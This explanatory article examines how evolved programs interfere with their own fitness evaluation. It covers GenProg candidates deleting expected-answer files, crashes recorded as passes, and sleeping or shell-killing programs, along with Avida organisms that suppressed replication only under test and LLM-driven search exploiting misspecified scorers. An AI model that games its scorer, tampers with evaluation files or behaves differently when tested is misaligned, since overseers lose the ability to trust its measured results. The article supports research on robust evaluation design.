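# Evolved programs that interfere with their own fitness evaluation in genetic programming

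## How does genetic programming score a program, and what counts as interference?

Genetic programming (GP) is a search method that breeds computer programs. It varies a population of programs, runs and scores each one, and keeps those that score best. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, trace the idea to Alan Turing in 1950 and credit John Koza's work, especially his 1992 book, with the field's standard form. Because the search runs programs that no person has written or read, some of them crash the scoring system, delay it, or change the files it scores against. Researchers mostly shared such incidents by word of mouth until Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected a number of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

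### The loop

Each program awaiting a score is called a candidate. In Koza's form of genetic programming, a candidate is a tree. For example, the formula (x × y) − (x + 2) has a minus sign at its root and two branches, one for the product and one for the sum. The first candidates are random trees, and later ones come from earlier ones through mutation or crossover. Mutation replaces a randomly chosen branch with a new random one, so that x + 2 might become sin(x). Crossover replaces it with a branch from a second candidate. Most of the children are worse than their parents, but a few are better, and the search progresses by building on those.

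Genetic programming compares candidate programs using a fitness function, a rule that turns each candidate's behaviour into a score. GenProg, for example, is a system that breeds repairs for faulty C programs. In *GenProg*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues give a candidate one point for each test of ordinary behaviour it passes and ten for passing the test that exposes the bug. With five ordinary tests and one bug test, the best possible score is 15.

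The scores then decide which candidates become parents. In tournament selection, a common method, the search draws a few candidates at random, makes the one with the best score a parent, and repeats this until it has enough parents. Only the order of the scores matters, so a candidate that wins a tournament by a thousand points gets no more children from it than one that wins by one point.

This slows the spread of a false high score only slightly. Suppose a share p of the population holds the top score and each tournament draws k candidates. The share of parents with that score is then about 1 − (1 − p)^k, and if the copies pass on unchanged, after t rounds it is about 1 − (1 − p)^(k^t). In a population of 1,000 with tournaments of seven, copies of one candidate with a false perfect score would make up 0.7% of the population after one round, 5% after two, 29% after three, and 91% after four.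 Mutation and crossover break some of the copies, so real takeovers are slower, but a single wrong entry in the score table can still ruin a run within a few generations.

The same holds for LLM-driven search, in which a large language model writes or edits the candidates and an automatic harness scores them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe one such system, AlphaEvolve, whose evaluator they call the "fitness function" in the old GP sense. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that once one candidate with an inflated score dominates parent selection in these systems, the rest of the search is effectively meaningless.

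### One evaluation, step by step

McDermott and O'Reilly point out that GP handles a program in two ways. During mutation and crossover, the program is data, a tree that the search cuts and splices, and it can't do anything itself. During scoring, it runs as code and can do whatever the language and the operating system permit. It can usually reach the harness, which is the code, files and processes that run the candidates, apply the fitness function and record the scores. For example, a harness that tests candidate sorting programs might use 3 1 2 as a test input and 1 2 3 as the expected output.

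The harness first builds the candidate, either by compiling the source text or by loading the tree into an interpreter. The candidate normally isn't running yet, so it can't affect anything. The most common failure is a compile error, which GenProg scores as zero. The exception is a program that takes part in its own build. Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, notes in the keynote talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* that some language interpreters compile parts of themselves with themselves. A broken candidate of this kind can hang the harness before any test begins.

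The harness then runs the candidate, either as a function inside its own process or as a separate process. If they run in the same process, they share memory, and in a language without memory protection a stray write by the candidate can overwrite the harness's variables, including the scores. If the candidate runs as a separate process, the operating system keeps their memory separate, but the candidate still normally runs under the same user account as the harness. It can therefore open, change or delete the files that the harness can, start further processes, and send a kill signal to the harness.

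The candidate next receives its inputs through the command line, an input stream or a file. A candidate that can open one file in the test folder can often open the others, which may include other test inputs and the expected answers. If the folder is writable, a candidate can also alter an input, which changes the problem for the candidates tested after it.

The harness now waits for the candidate to finish and collects its output and its exit status, a small number that by convention is zero when a program ends without error. At this step the candidate controls how long the harness waits (unless there is a time limit), how much text it outputs and what exit status it returns. It can also leave a child process running after it ends.

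Most candidates have stopped by the time the harness compares outputs, but any changes they made on disk remain. If a candidate has changed the file of expected answers to 3 1 2, the harness will compare against 3 1 2. Other candidates are still running during the comparison. *Current challenges in automatic software repair* (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, 2013) gives the example of a web server test that fetches a page and compares it with a stored copy. The server has to be running for the test to work, so it is still running while the harness judges it.

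Last, the harness records the score in memory or in a log. A candidate or leftover child process with write access to that log could change any entry, including its own. Le Goues and colleagues recommended a time limit and a sandbox "for full safety", but the harness could run without the sandbox. A sandbox is an enclosure, such as a virtual machine, that limits what a running candidate can reach.

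### Crashing, stalling and manipulating

Interference is anything a candidate does that stops, delays or corrupts the harness's measurement of it or of other candidates. The term implies no purpose. A candidate that corrupts the score table through a misplaced pointer has interfered with it, whether or not its ancestors scored higher by doing the same. Three invented cases from a population of 1,000 sorting programs show the main forms.

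In the first case, a candidate crashes the harness, which runs every candidate inside the harness's own process. Candidate 412 writes numbers past the end of an array, overwriting memory that the harness needs. The process crashes, and the 411 scores it was holding in memory are lost.

A program can also interfere less visibly, by stalling the evaluation. For example, if candidate 412 contains a loop whose counter never advances and the harness has no time limit, the 588 candidates after it are never evaluated.

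The third form is manipulating what the harness reads or records. Here candidate 412 prints its input, 3 1 2, without sorting it, but a mutation has also given it an instruction that overwrites the file of expected answers with the same text. The harness compares 3 1 2 with 3 1 2 and gives it full marks. Candidate 413 then sorts correctly and prints 1 2 3, but fails because the file still contains 3 1 2.

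Unlike a crash or a stall, manipulation can give a candidate a score it did not earn even if the harness has no other fault. A candidate that crashes or stalls the harness normally loses its score, as do all the others, though a badly written harness can record either failure as a pass.

### When the harness works and the score is still wrong

A well-known GenProg repair looks like a fourth case and is not one. MIT Lincoln Labs tried the system on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests, in Weimer's summary, checked that "the output of sort is in sorted order", and GenProg's repair was a program that always output nothing. Lehman and colleagues tell it the same way: the repaired program returned an empty list, and the tests did not count an empty list as out of order. (The two accounts are not independent, since Weimer is an author of both, and neither prints the tests.)

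A list is in order if each number is no larger than the one after it. An empty list has no neighbouring numbers, so a checker that looks for a badly ordered pair finds none. Sorting also requires the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input, including any repeats. If the tests check only for order, a program that always printed 1 2 3 would pass them too. According to Weimer, more tests produced a better repair.

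The harness built the program, ran it, collected a real output and applied its scoring rule correctly, but the rule rewarded something its author did not want. This is a misspecified fitness function. The empty list and the overwritten answer file are both exploits, behaviours that earn a high score without doing the task, but they need different repairs. More complete sorting tests would catch the empty list, but a candidate that can overwrite the answers could still pass them. Preventing the overwriting takes a sandbox, which would not have stopped the empty list.

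A working test to separate them is whether the candidate would keep its score if only its outputs, including its exit status, were passed to an identical scorer that it could not touch. The program that overwrote the answers would not. The untouched scorer still holds 1 2 3, so candidate 412 drops from full marks to none and candidate 413 gets its marks back. The program that returns an empty list keeps its score, because the second scorer has the same gap in its rule.

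For crashes and stalls, the test has to cover the whole population. The candidate that killed the harness has no score to keep, but the other 999 are missing scores that the untouched scorer would have given them. The same is true of the endless loop. The test misses a candidate that sorts correctly but takes six hours, because it keeps its score even though it delays every candidate behind it. Detecting that delay requires measuring run time.

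Applying the test also requires rerunning the candidate somewhere it can't reach the expected answers. Otherwise, a candidate might open the file of expected answers and print the contents as its own output, and a second scorer would give that saved output full marks again.

LLM-driven search has produced exploits similar to the sorting case. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined a task in which candidate programs schedule 300 database transactions and the scorer measures throughput. The best program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. In the worst-affected run, the 69 top-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit. When the researchers gave credit only to programs that scheduled every transaction, the search method's advantage over independent sampling fell from 5.06 times to 1.02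 times.

Another of their tasks is harder to classify. Candidates planned data transfers across a network, and the simulator calculated the cost from network data that the candidates supplied. Some supplied false data, so the simulator calculated a fraction of the true cost. By the working test this is a misspecified fitness function, even though it feels like tampering with the scorer. The false data was part of the program's output, and the low cost recurred when Oved and colleagues ran the programs again. The fix is to take the prices from the real network.

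A scorer can also be too weak even when the candidate doesn't interfere with it. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that some of the tests used to accept GenProg's patches checked only for an exit status of zero and ignored the program's output. For 37 of the 55 defects that GenProg had reportedly repaired, none of the reported patches gave correct output even on the test suite's own inputs. The same patches would have passed even if the tests had been protected from modification.

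Not everyone draws the line here. Lehman and colleagues file the empty list under "misspecified fitness functions" together with a case in which a candidate deleted the answer files. Arguably they belong together, because a harness that lets candidates delete its files is also badly specified. Work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, separates the two. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, where the agent exploits a misspecified reward function, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that tampering is possible because the reward function is itself a computer program, with source code and an output that can be changed. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds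 A Way*, also put gamed training signals and broken environment constraints in separate groups, but call their categories "somewhat overlapping".

The overlap is clearest when an output breaks the scorer. Suppose a sorting candidate prints a number a billion digits long, and the scorer runs out of memory reading it. The candidate has affected nothing but its own output. An identical scorer on another machine would also crash if given that output, so the working test does not distinguish the two situations. Lehman and colleagues record a similar real case, in which a tic-tac-toe player won by naming squares so distant that its opponents ran out of memory. Such an output counts as interference because it stops the measurement, but confining the candidate does not prevent it, so the fix has to go into the code that reads the output.

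## What did GenProg's evolved programs do to their test harness?

Weimer listed seven incidents in the slides for his 2013 keynote on GenProg. Evolved programs deleted the file of expected answers, crashed in a way that counted as success, slept forever, killed the shell that launched them, used up the machine's memory, hung the build and sent so much email that it looked like spam. The slides give each incident only a line or two. Other papers and files from the project, and an audit by an outside group, show how some of the incidents happened.

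### How GenProg breeds a repair

GenProg, which dates from 2009, takes a C program with a bug, a few tests the program passes, and at least one test it fails because of the bug. Each candidate is a modified copy of that program. A mutation deletes a statement, swaps two statements, or inserts a copy of one statement after another. GenProg never writes a new statement. Le Goues and colleagues reasoned that a program with a mistake in one place often handles the same situation correctly elsewhere, so the inserted statement can come from anywhere in the program.

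GenProg also records which statements run during which tests. A statement gets a weight of 1 if it runs only during the failing test, typically 0.01 if it also runs during a passing test, and 0 if the failing test never reaches it. GenProg is more likely to mutate statements with higher weights. In one case, it repaired the web server nullhttpd, which crashed when a request gave a negative length for its contents. The repair sent the request to another part of the server that already checked the length.

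The bug test is worth ten points and each ordinary test is worth one, so an original program that passes five ordinary tests and fails the bug test starts with 5 points out of 15. A candidate that breaks every ordinary feature but no longer shows the bug gets 10, so it beats the original in a tournament. The weights push the search towards fixing the bug, but they also make a false pass on the bug test worth twice as much as passing all five ordinary tests.

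Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, applied the same approach to assembly code, the human-readable form of a processor's instructions. Each candidate is a list of instructions, and the search copies, deletes and swaps them without regard to what they do.

### Why ordinary software could reach the harness

An evolved formula such as (x × y) − (x + 2) can return a wrong number, but it can't open a file, because the researcher chose only arithmetic functions as its building blocks. GenProg's building blocks were the operations the faulty program already performed. Its subjects included two web servers, a directory server, a file-transfer server and the PHP interpreter. Programs like these open files, accept network connections, and start and stop other processes. According to Le Goues and colleagues, nobody had previously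 used genetic programming to evolve off-the-shelf software.

A mutation can cause damage using instructions the program already contains. Suppose a program stores the name of its temporary file in a variable and deletes that file before it exits. If a mutation removes the line that sets the variable, the variable may still hold another file's name, and the cleanup code then deletes that file instead. In assembly code, a smaller edit can have the same effect, because one misplaced instruction can change what a deletion call receives. Schulte and colleagues warned that their mutations included no safety checks, so a candidate could execute arbitrary code on the machine that scored it. They left two programs, atris and flex, out of their comparison because the existing tests "did not sufficiently isolate runaway and ill-behaved variants".

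GenProg's harness was also more exposed than one that scores formulas, which can call a function and read back a number. It ran shell scripts around test suites that developers had written for their own use, compared files on disk and interpreted exit codes. Le Goues (2014), in *ManyBugs/README*, describes the setup for a collection of 185 defects that the project released. A script copies each candidate's changed files into one shared source directory, rebuilds the program there, and usually tests it in place. Le Goues says that this saves time and configuration effort. But if one candidate damages a file that the rebuild does not replace, the file is still damaged when the next candidate is tested.

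### The deleted answers

The file deletion comes from the work on binary and assembly repairs. According to Weimer, the test compared your-output.txt with trusted-output.txt, and GenProg's repair deleted the trusted file and output nothing. This is manipulation because the repair changed what the harness compared against.

The slide doesn't show why a missing file counted as a match. The standard Unix comparison tool, diff, reports an error if either file is missing, and a harness that treated every error as a failed test would have rejected the candidate. GenProg's harness must have been less strict. Perhaps it read both files into memory and treated a missing file as empty, in which case empty output would match.

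Lehman and colleagues give a different account, in which the fitness function rewarded candidates for output that differed little from the target files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, but when the researchers inspected them, all were still visibly broken. One candidate had deleted the target files, and the test function then gave perfect scores to it and "to all of its peers".

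The two versions don't quite fit together. If the harness treated the missing target file as empty, only candidates that printed nothing would match it. For every candidate to score perfectly whatever it printed, the harness would have to work differently, perhaps by going through the target file line by line and counting mismatches. With no target file, it would count no mismatches, and the program that deleted the file could have printed anything. Both versions could still be accurate if the other candidates also printed nothing, as broken programs often do.

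The deletion is poorly documented. Lehman and colleagues cite the 2010 assembly paper as their source, but that paper doesn't mention it. The paper describes a virtual machine and a time limit, and its fitness function counts passed tests instead of measuring differences. Weimer's slide doesn't give the program's name, a date or any code. A later lecture of his, *Automated Program Repair*, describes the incident in the same words.

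The remaining evidence is testimony, but it comes from people well placed to give it. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer all co-authored the 2018 collection of first-hand accounts. The deletion very probably happened. It is much less certain how the scorer handled the missing file and how many candidates benefited.

Neither account records a specific repair to the harness. Lehman and colleagues discuss this case together with the sleeping programs and the empty-list repair, and say that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually worked. Weimer blames the tests, commenting on the slide "Garbage In, Garbage Out". In 2013 his closing lesson was that integrating with existing tests is hard, which describes a fault in the harness. In the later lecture, after the same list of incidents, his lesson was that "saying what you mean" is hard, which describes a misspecified fitness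 function.

### The crash that counted as a pass

The best-documented incident involves PHP. Weimer reports that PHP's own test harness and GenProg's wrapper around it interpreted exit statuses differently, so a candidate that always crashed with a segmentation fault (a crash caused by accessing memory the program isn't allowed to use) was recorded as passing. Weimer's slides give no code, but Qi and colleagues printed the relevant lines from GenProg's published files. The harness runs a test through the system() function, shifts the result right by eight bits, and accepts the patch if that leaves zero.

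When a Unix process ends, its parent can collect a 16-bit number called the wait status. If the process ended on its own, the upper eight bits hold its exit code. If a signal killed it, the lowest seven bits hold the signal's number, and the next bit up shows whether the system saved a core dump, a copy of the program's memory. A segmentation fault is signal 11. The values below are reconstructed from this convention because they appear in neither source.

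| How the test ended | Upper byte | Lower byte | Wait status | After the shift | Harness records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit code 0 | 00000000 | 00000000 | 0 | 0 | pass |
| Exit code 1 | 00000001 | 00000000 | 256 | 1 | fail |
| Segmentation fault | 00000000 | 00001011 | 11 | 0 | pass |
| Segmentation fault with core dump | 00000000 | 10001011 | 139 | 0 | pass |

The shift discards the byte that recorded the crash. If the harness had compared the full number with zero, it would have rejected both crashes.

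The reconstruction assumes that the shell system() starts to run the command replaces itself with that command. Some shells do this when there is only one command, and the harness then receives the raw status shown in the table. A shell that keeps running instead reports the crash as an ordinary exit code, by convention 128 plus the signal number. This is also 139, but it is stored in the upper byte, so it remains after the shift and counts as a failure. The same crashing candidate could therefore pass on one machine and fail on another.

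Qi and colleagues found a second fault in GenProg's harness. The script that ran PHP's tests was itself written in PHP, and the harness ran it with the patched interpreter, so each candidate interpreter executed the script that tested it. An interpreter that immediately exits with code 0 passes every test, because it exits before the script runs any of them. In the slides for their conference talk, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), they reduce an accepted PHP patch to a main function that only calls exit(0).

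This second fault also makes the crash a case of interference. The crash reached the harness because the candidate was running the test script. If a sound copy of PHP had run the script, the script could have detected the crash and returned a failing exit code, and the candidate would have lost its score. Considered alone, the crash looks like a misspecified fitness function by the earlier working test, since an identical scorer that received the same crash status would make the same mistake with the shift.

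It also reached published results. In 2012 GenProg's developers reported 414 patches covering 55 of 105 defects, and 196 of those patches were for 28 defects in PHP. Qi and colleagues reran the tests and found that only 29 of the 196, covering five defects, produced correct output. They attribute GenProg's acceptance of the other 167 to the connection between its harness and PHP's test script. (One sentence in their paper puts the number of wrong patches at 138, but 167 is the figure that agrees with its totals.)

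That is 40% of all the patches GenProg's developers had reported. PHP also accounts for 23 of the 37 defects for which GenProg's reported repairs all failed their own tests. Most of the other bad patches (137) were for the image library libtiff, where the tests were simply weak. Qi and colleagues do not say how many of the PHP patches crashed and how many exited early. Weimer gives no counts for the other incidents.

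GenProg's developers had fixed the crash error by the time Qi and colleagues submitted their paper, but the harness still ran PHP's tests with the patched interpreter. Qi and colleagues fixed both faults and reran GenProg wherever it had produced an incorrect patch. In the first round, they got 13 new patches, all incorrect and none for PHP. After they added two more tests, GenProg produced no patches. The reruns also used stronger test suites, so they don't show the effect of fixing the harness alone. The project's page for the benchmark, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, thanks Qi and colleagues and acknowledges that some of the test suites can't support strong claims about correctness.

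Before a search starts, GenProg runs what Weimer calls a "sanity check" to confirm that the original program compiles, passes the ordinary tests and fails the bug tests. This caught a large fraction of the team's early difficulties in reproducing bugs, but it tries the harness only on the original program. The shift handles exit codes of 0 and 1 correctly, so the PHP harness would have passed the check unless the bug under repair was itself a crash. A dummy program that always crashes would have exposed the error, and in the same talk Weimer recommends trying one.

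### Sleeping, killing the shell and exhausting memory

Weimer puts the next three incidents under the heading "Sandboxing", together with the email, and gives no specific remedy for any of them.

The sleeping programs stalled the evaluation because the harness limited processor time rather than elapsed time. Le Goues's guide describes a small program called limit that applies this cap to each test. The cap guarded against endless loops, which keep using processor time until they reach it. A sleeping process uses almost no processor time, so it can stay under the cap for years while the harness waits.

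Weimer writes that the programs slept "to avoid" the cap, and Lehman and colleagues write that GenProg produced them "in response" to it. Neither says that a sleeping program scored well. A test that never finishes usually earns no credit, so the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the cap did not stop these programs, whereas a limit on elapsed time would.

Other candidates killed the parent shell, the process that had launched them. Normal Unix permissions allow this when both run under the same user account. Weimer doesn't say how the candidates did it, but a small edit could be enough. A server might store a helper's process number in a variable and use it to stop the helper when the server shuts down. If a mutation removes the line that stores the number, the variable may still contain zero. A signal sent to process zero goes to every process in the sender's group, which usually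 includes the script running the test. The script dies before it can report a result. If the killed shell was running the whole search, the search stops too.

The third incident crashed GenProg itself. Some candidates allocated memory in an endless loop. Linux often lets programs reserve more memory than the machine has, and when memory runs out, its OOM (out-of-memory) killer ends a process, which was sometimes GenProg. Weimer says the killer chose GenProg "randomly", but the choice follows a formula that gives heavy weight to memory use. The formula does not guarantee that the candidate responsible is killed first, and a harness that holds a whole population in memory may score high enough to be killed instead.

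A memory shortage can also corrupt scores without killing the harness. Weimer points out that a test command can fail because either the test or the whole machine ran out of memory. If the machine ran out, a sound candidate could fail a test because another candidate running at the same time used too much memory. The harness has to distinguish the two cases by the status it gets back, which the PHP wrapper was already misreading.

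### Endless loops during compilation

The GenProg team expected and guarded against endless loops in tests, but Weimer says they did not expect them in compilation. These loops came from programs that take part in their own build, such as language interpreters. If a mutation puts an endless loop in one of these programs, the build never finishes, and a time limit that covers only the tests never starts.

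Schulte and colleagues described a related stall with a different cause in 2010. When they gave mutated assembly code to gcc, a standard compiler, or to as, the assembler, the tool "would often stall indefinitely" without reporting an error. The candidate's text alone could hang a trusted tool before any of the candidate had run. They put an eight-second timeout on this step as well as on the tests. That timeout would also stop an interpreter that loops during its own build. The keynote does not date the compilation loops, so it's unclear whether the team encountered them before or after adopting the timeout.

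### The email

Some candidates emailed developers so often that Amazon, which rented the team its EC2 machines, warned the team that it took them for spammers. Weimer does not name the program. The software may have had a built-in way to report failures to its maintainers, which would be harmless in normal use, but a genetic search produces many failures. With 40 candidates, ten generations and six tests, typical settings for GenProg, a single run can execute 2,400 tests. If one in ten sent a message, that would be 240 emails, and Le Goues and colleagues made 100 such runs for each program they studied.

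The email is the only listed incident that did not obviously disturb any score. It was a side effect, a change that a running program makes outside its returned output, and would have interfered with evaluation only if Amazon had shut the machines down. Limits on time and memory would not reliably have prevented it, since sending a message takes little of either. EC2's virtual machines also did not prevent it, because the candidates running inside them could still reach the network.

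## Can a program confined to its own memory and outputs still upset its evaluation?

GenProg's candidates could delete files, kill processes and send email because the software they came from already did these things. One precaution is to evolve programs in a language that has no instructions for files, processes or networks, so that a program can change only its own memory and outputs. Researchers in artificial life, who study evolution in populations of computer programs, were doing this by about 1990. Confinement protected the host machine, but some confined programs still passed tests that should have removed them, and one evolved player won matches by crashing its opponents.

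### Competition and parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds digital organisms, which are self-copying programs that compete for processor time and memory. Thomas Ray, a biologist, gave Tierra no explicit fitness function. He thought selection by criteria fixed in advance could never be as creative as natural selection, because organisms could not find ways to succeed that the experimenter had not thought of.

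Ray starts a run by placing one hand-written organism of 80 instructions in a memory that holds 60,000. The organism finds the addresses of its beginning and end, subtracts them to get its length, reserves a block of that size and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. It then splits off the copy, which gets its own simulated processor. The simulator gives each processor a short turn in rotation. It also flips a random bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so some offspring differ from their parents.

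When about 375 organisms have filled 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts removing them. It generally removes the oldest first, but organisms whose instructions keep producing errors are removed sooner. Organisms that copy themselves quickly, take up little memory and make few errors therefore leave more descendants, without anyone having to score them.

The first parasites in Tierra came from a single flipped bit. A Tierran jump instruction specifies a short pattern of zeros and ones instead of a numbered address, and the simulator searches nearby memory for the complementary pattern and continues from there. In the original organism, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. If a mutation changes the third digit of 1100, the start of the copying routine is now marked as the end of the program. The organism then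 calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and produces offspring without the copying routine.

That offspring lacks the copying routine, so it can't reproduce alone. When it calls the routine, however, the simulator's search continues into neighbouring memory, usually for 200 to 400 instructions. If the search finds another organism's copying routine, the short program runs it and copies itself. Tierra allows this because it protects each organism's memory only against writing, so any organism can read and execute any other's code. The parasites could use the code of dead neighbours as well as living ones, because the reaper leaves dead organisms' code in place.

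The original organism executes 813 instructions for each copy of itself after the first, or about ten for every instruction copied. A parasite of 45 instructions should therefore need to execute a little over half as many. If every processor gets turns of the same length, the parasite reproduces faster than its host. Ray could also make the turns proportional to an organism's length, which removes this advantage. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions. They did not directly damage their hosts but competed with them for space.

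Hyper-parasites also evolved, and they took processor time from the parasites. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes one that had the same length as the original organism but differed from it in 19 instructions. When a parasite's processor entered the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine jumped into the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop instead of returning control to the parasite. The loop reloaded the processor with the hyper-parasite's location and length, so from then on the processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. The parasites died out, and the population became genetically uniform. Organisms of 61 instructions then evolved that could reproduce only next to similar neighbours, because they passed control back and forth. Cheats of 27 instructions later settled between them and captured control as it passed.

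Tierra has no fitness score, but processor time plays a similar role because an organism needs it to reproduce. The hyper-parasite diverted another program's processor time without overwriting that program's code. Similarly, if a GP harness runs all its candidates in one shared memory, one candidate might earn its score by running a neighbour's code, even if no candidate can overwrite another.

How programs can affect one another depends on the access the simulator allows. In *Evolving Assembly Code in an Adversarial Environment*, Maliukov, Weiss and colleagues (2024) used genetic programming to evolve players for CodeGuru Xtreme, a contest in which short programs share one simulated memory and can overwrite each other. A program loses when it executes an illegal instruction, so overwriting an opponent's code is a good way to win. Even so, the researchers found that the search on its own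 seldom produced useful memory writes, so they added terms to the fitness function that rewarded writing to memory.

### Why Ray held that the organisms could not escape

Ray's most urgent reason for simulating a computer was safety, since self-copying programs in real machine code might evolve into viruses that kept changing and were hard to eradicate. He argued that Tierran programs are "nothing more than data on a real computer" and no more dangerous than a text file. The real processor executes only the simulator, which looks up each Tierran instruction and carries out one of 32 operations, such as adding one to a number, copying a value within the simulated memory or jumping to another place in it. If none of those operations deletes files, a Tierran program can't delete a file on the real computer.

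The microbiologist Richard Lenski made the same argument about Avida, a later, similar system. He told Discover (2005) that Avida was its own quarantine, because its organisms could exist only in its language and would "drop dead" outside it.

Ray also suggested that real machine code might not support much evolution, because almost any mutation breaks it. If so, there would be no danger of evolving viruses. In later work, however, Schulte and colleagues bred working repairs by mutating assembly code, and Maliukov and colleagues evolved winning programs from randomly generated code for the 8086, a real processor. Neither group bred self-copying programs, and Maliukov's group used a grammar to keep its instructions legal. Still, real machine code can evolve under some conditions, so the safety of a system like Tierra has to depend on the simulator.

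If the Tierra simulator did not check an address before writing to it, a Tierran program could change memory outside the simulation, including the queues that determine which organisms run and which die. A correct simulator would prevent this, but an experimenter's measurements of the organisms could still be wrong.

### Avida's organisms and the separate test

In Avida, organisms receive numbers as inputs, and an organism that performs certain tasks on them, such as adding two of them, runs faster and so can copy itself sooner. Charles Ofria, who directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, used the system to study evolution at high mutation rates. At those rates, a slow copier can beat a fast one if mutations do less harm to its offspring, a finding Caltech summarised as "survival of the flattest". Ofria wanted to study this robustness to mutation separately from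 the advantage of performing tasks, so he tried to stop the organisms from getting any faster.

Lehman and colleagues, including Ofria, describe a system that paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment. The system removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent and otherwise returned it to the population. Copying speeds should then have stayed level or fallen. They stayed level at first but later began to rise.

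Ofria eventually found that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. In the population, where the inputs varied, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

This requires only an instruction whose effect depends on the input, not foresight. Suppose the test always supplied the number 7 first. An organism that performed a rewarded task unless the first number was 7 would look no faster than its parent in the test but would run faster almost everywhere else. Random mutation would rarely produce such an organism, but the test immediately removed any mutant that was faster both in the test and outside it, so the only faster mutants left to multiply were those whose speed did not show in the test.

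Two accounts differ on what the organisms did when they met the test inputs. Lehman and colleagues write that they appeared not to replicate at all. In 2005 Ofria told Discover that they stopped processing numbers, which would have lost them only the extra speed that processing gave them. Organisms could pass the test either way, since the rule removed only those that were faster than their parents.

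If Ofria compared each mutant's test result with its parent's, a single mutation that made a program halt completely in the test could also have freed a whole line of its descendants from the speed limit. The program's measured speed would have been zero. Any offspring that also halted would have tied with it and passed, no matter how fast they were in the population. Offspring with a mutation that made them copy themselves during the test, even slowly, would have been faster than their parent, and the system would have removed them.

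Ofria next gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the population. This helped, but speeds continued to rise. The organisms now used the randomness of the inputs to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test. If it passed, it could perform the task afterwards.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is an advantage. Suppose a task doubles an organism's copying speed and a mutant performs it half the time. The mutant has a 0.5 probability of passing the test, and if it passes, it grows on average 1.5 times as fast as its rivals. Relative to a rival that never performs the task, its expected numbers are 0.5 after the test, 0.75 after one round of copying and 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.125 after two, which more than makes up the loss from the test. The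 table gives the same calculation for other mutants.

| How often the mutant performs the task | Chance of passing | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.32 |
| 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 2.53 |
| 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 1.30 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation assumes that the system tests each mutant once and does not test its unmutated copies, which fits the description of a test triggered by mutation. If the system retested every organism in every round, the numbers of the mutant in the second row would change by a factor of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 each round, and it would die out. For a mutant that performs the task a fraction q of the time, the factor would be (1 − q)(1 + q) = 1 − q², which is always less than one. So the organisms benefited both from the randomness and from having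 one lucky result cover all later identical copies.

Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This measured organisms in the population where they competed, not in a separate place. An organism could still lower its measured speed by not performing a task, but it would then lose the benefit of performing it.

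The evidence is Ofria's own testimony, and neither account gives the organisms' code or any measured speeds. The 2005 article mentions neither the random inputs nor the lineage tracking, and it quotes Ofria as saying, "I can't get them to stop adapting". He may have found the solution later, or the article may have left it out. The later account is more complete, and the mechanism it describes could plausibly result from selection with the test he used.

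By the working test from the sorting examples, this was a misspecified fitness function, because an identical scorer that the organisms could not touch would have supplied the same inputs and produced the same scores. Lehman and colleagues also classify it that way. Isolating Avida more strictly would have made no difference, because the organisms used only the inputs that Ofria gave them.

### Outputs that broke the evaluator

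The outputs of Robert Feldt's aircraft controllers set off an arithmetic error in the simulator that scored them, without the controllers having to detect that they were being tested. In 1997, according to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. An incoming aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software slows it by varying the pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable or the pilot.

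Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The controllers were creating forces so large that the simulator could not store them, and the stored value sometimes came out as zero. A force of zero means no stress, so the simulator gave a perfect score to a controller that would have wrecked the aircraft.

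A huge number can turn into zero when it is too large for the integer that stores it. A 16-bit integer, for example, can hold values from 0 to 65,535, and adding one to 65,535 returns it to 0. A force of 65,536 units would be stored as 0 and a force of 65,540 as 4, so a controller could get a very good score without hitting zero exactly.

Lehman and colleagues call the error a floating-point overflow, but in the standard floating-point format, which computers use for numbers with fractions, a value that is too large becomes infinity. Integers can roll over to zero, so the simulator may have converted the force to an integer at some point. Lehman and colleagues also don't explain why an aircraft that met no force counted as having stopped. Perhaps the error affected only the stress calculation, and the simulator worked out the aircraft's motion separately.

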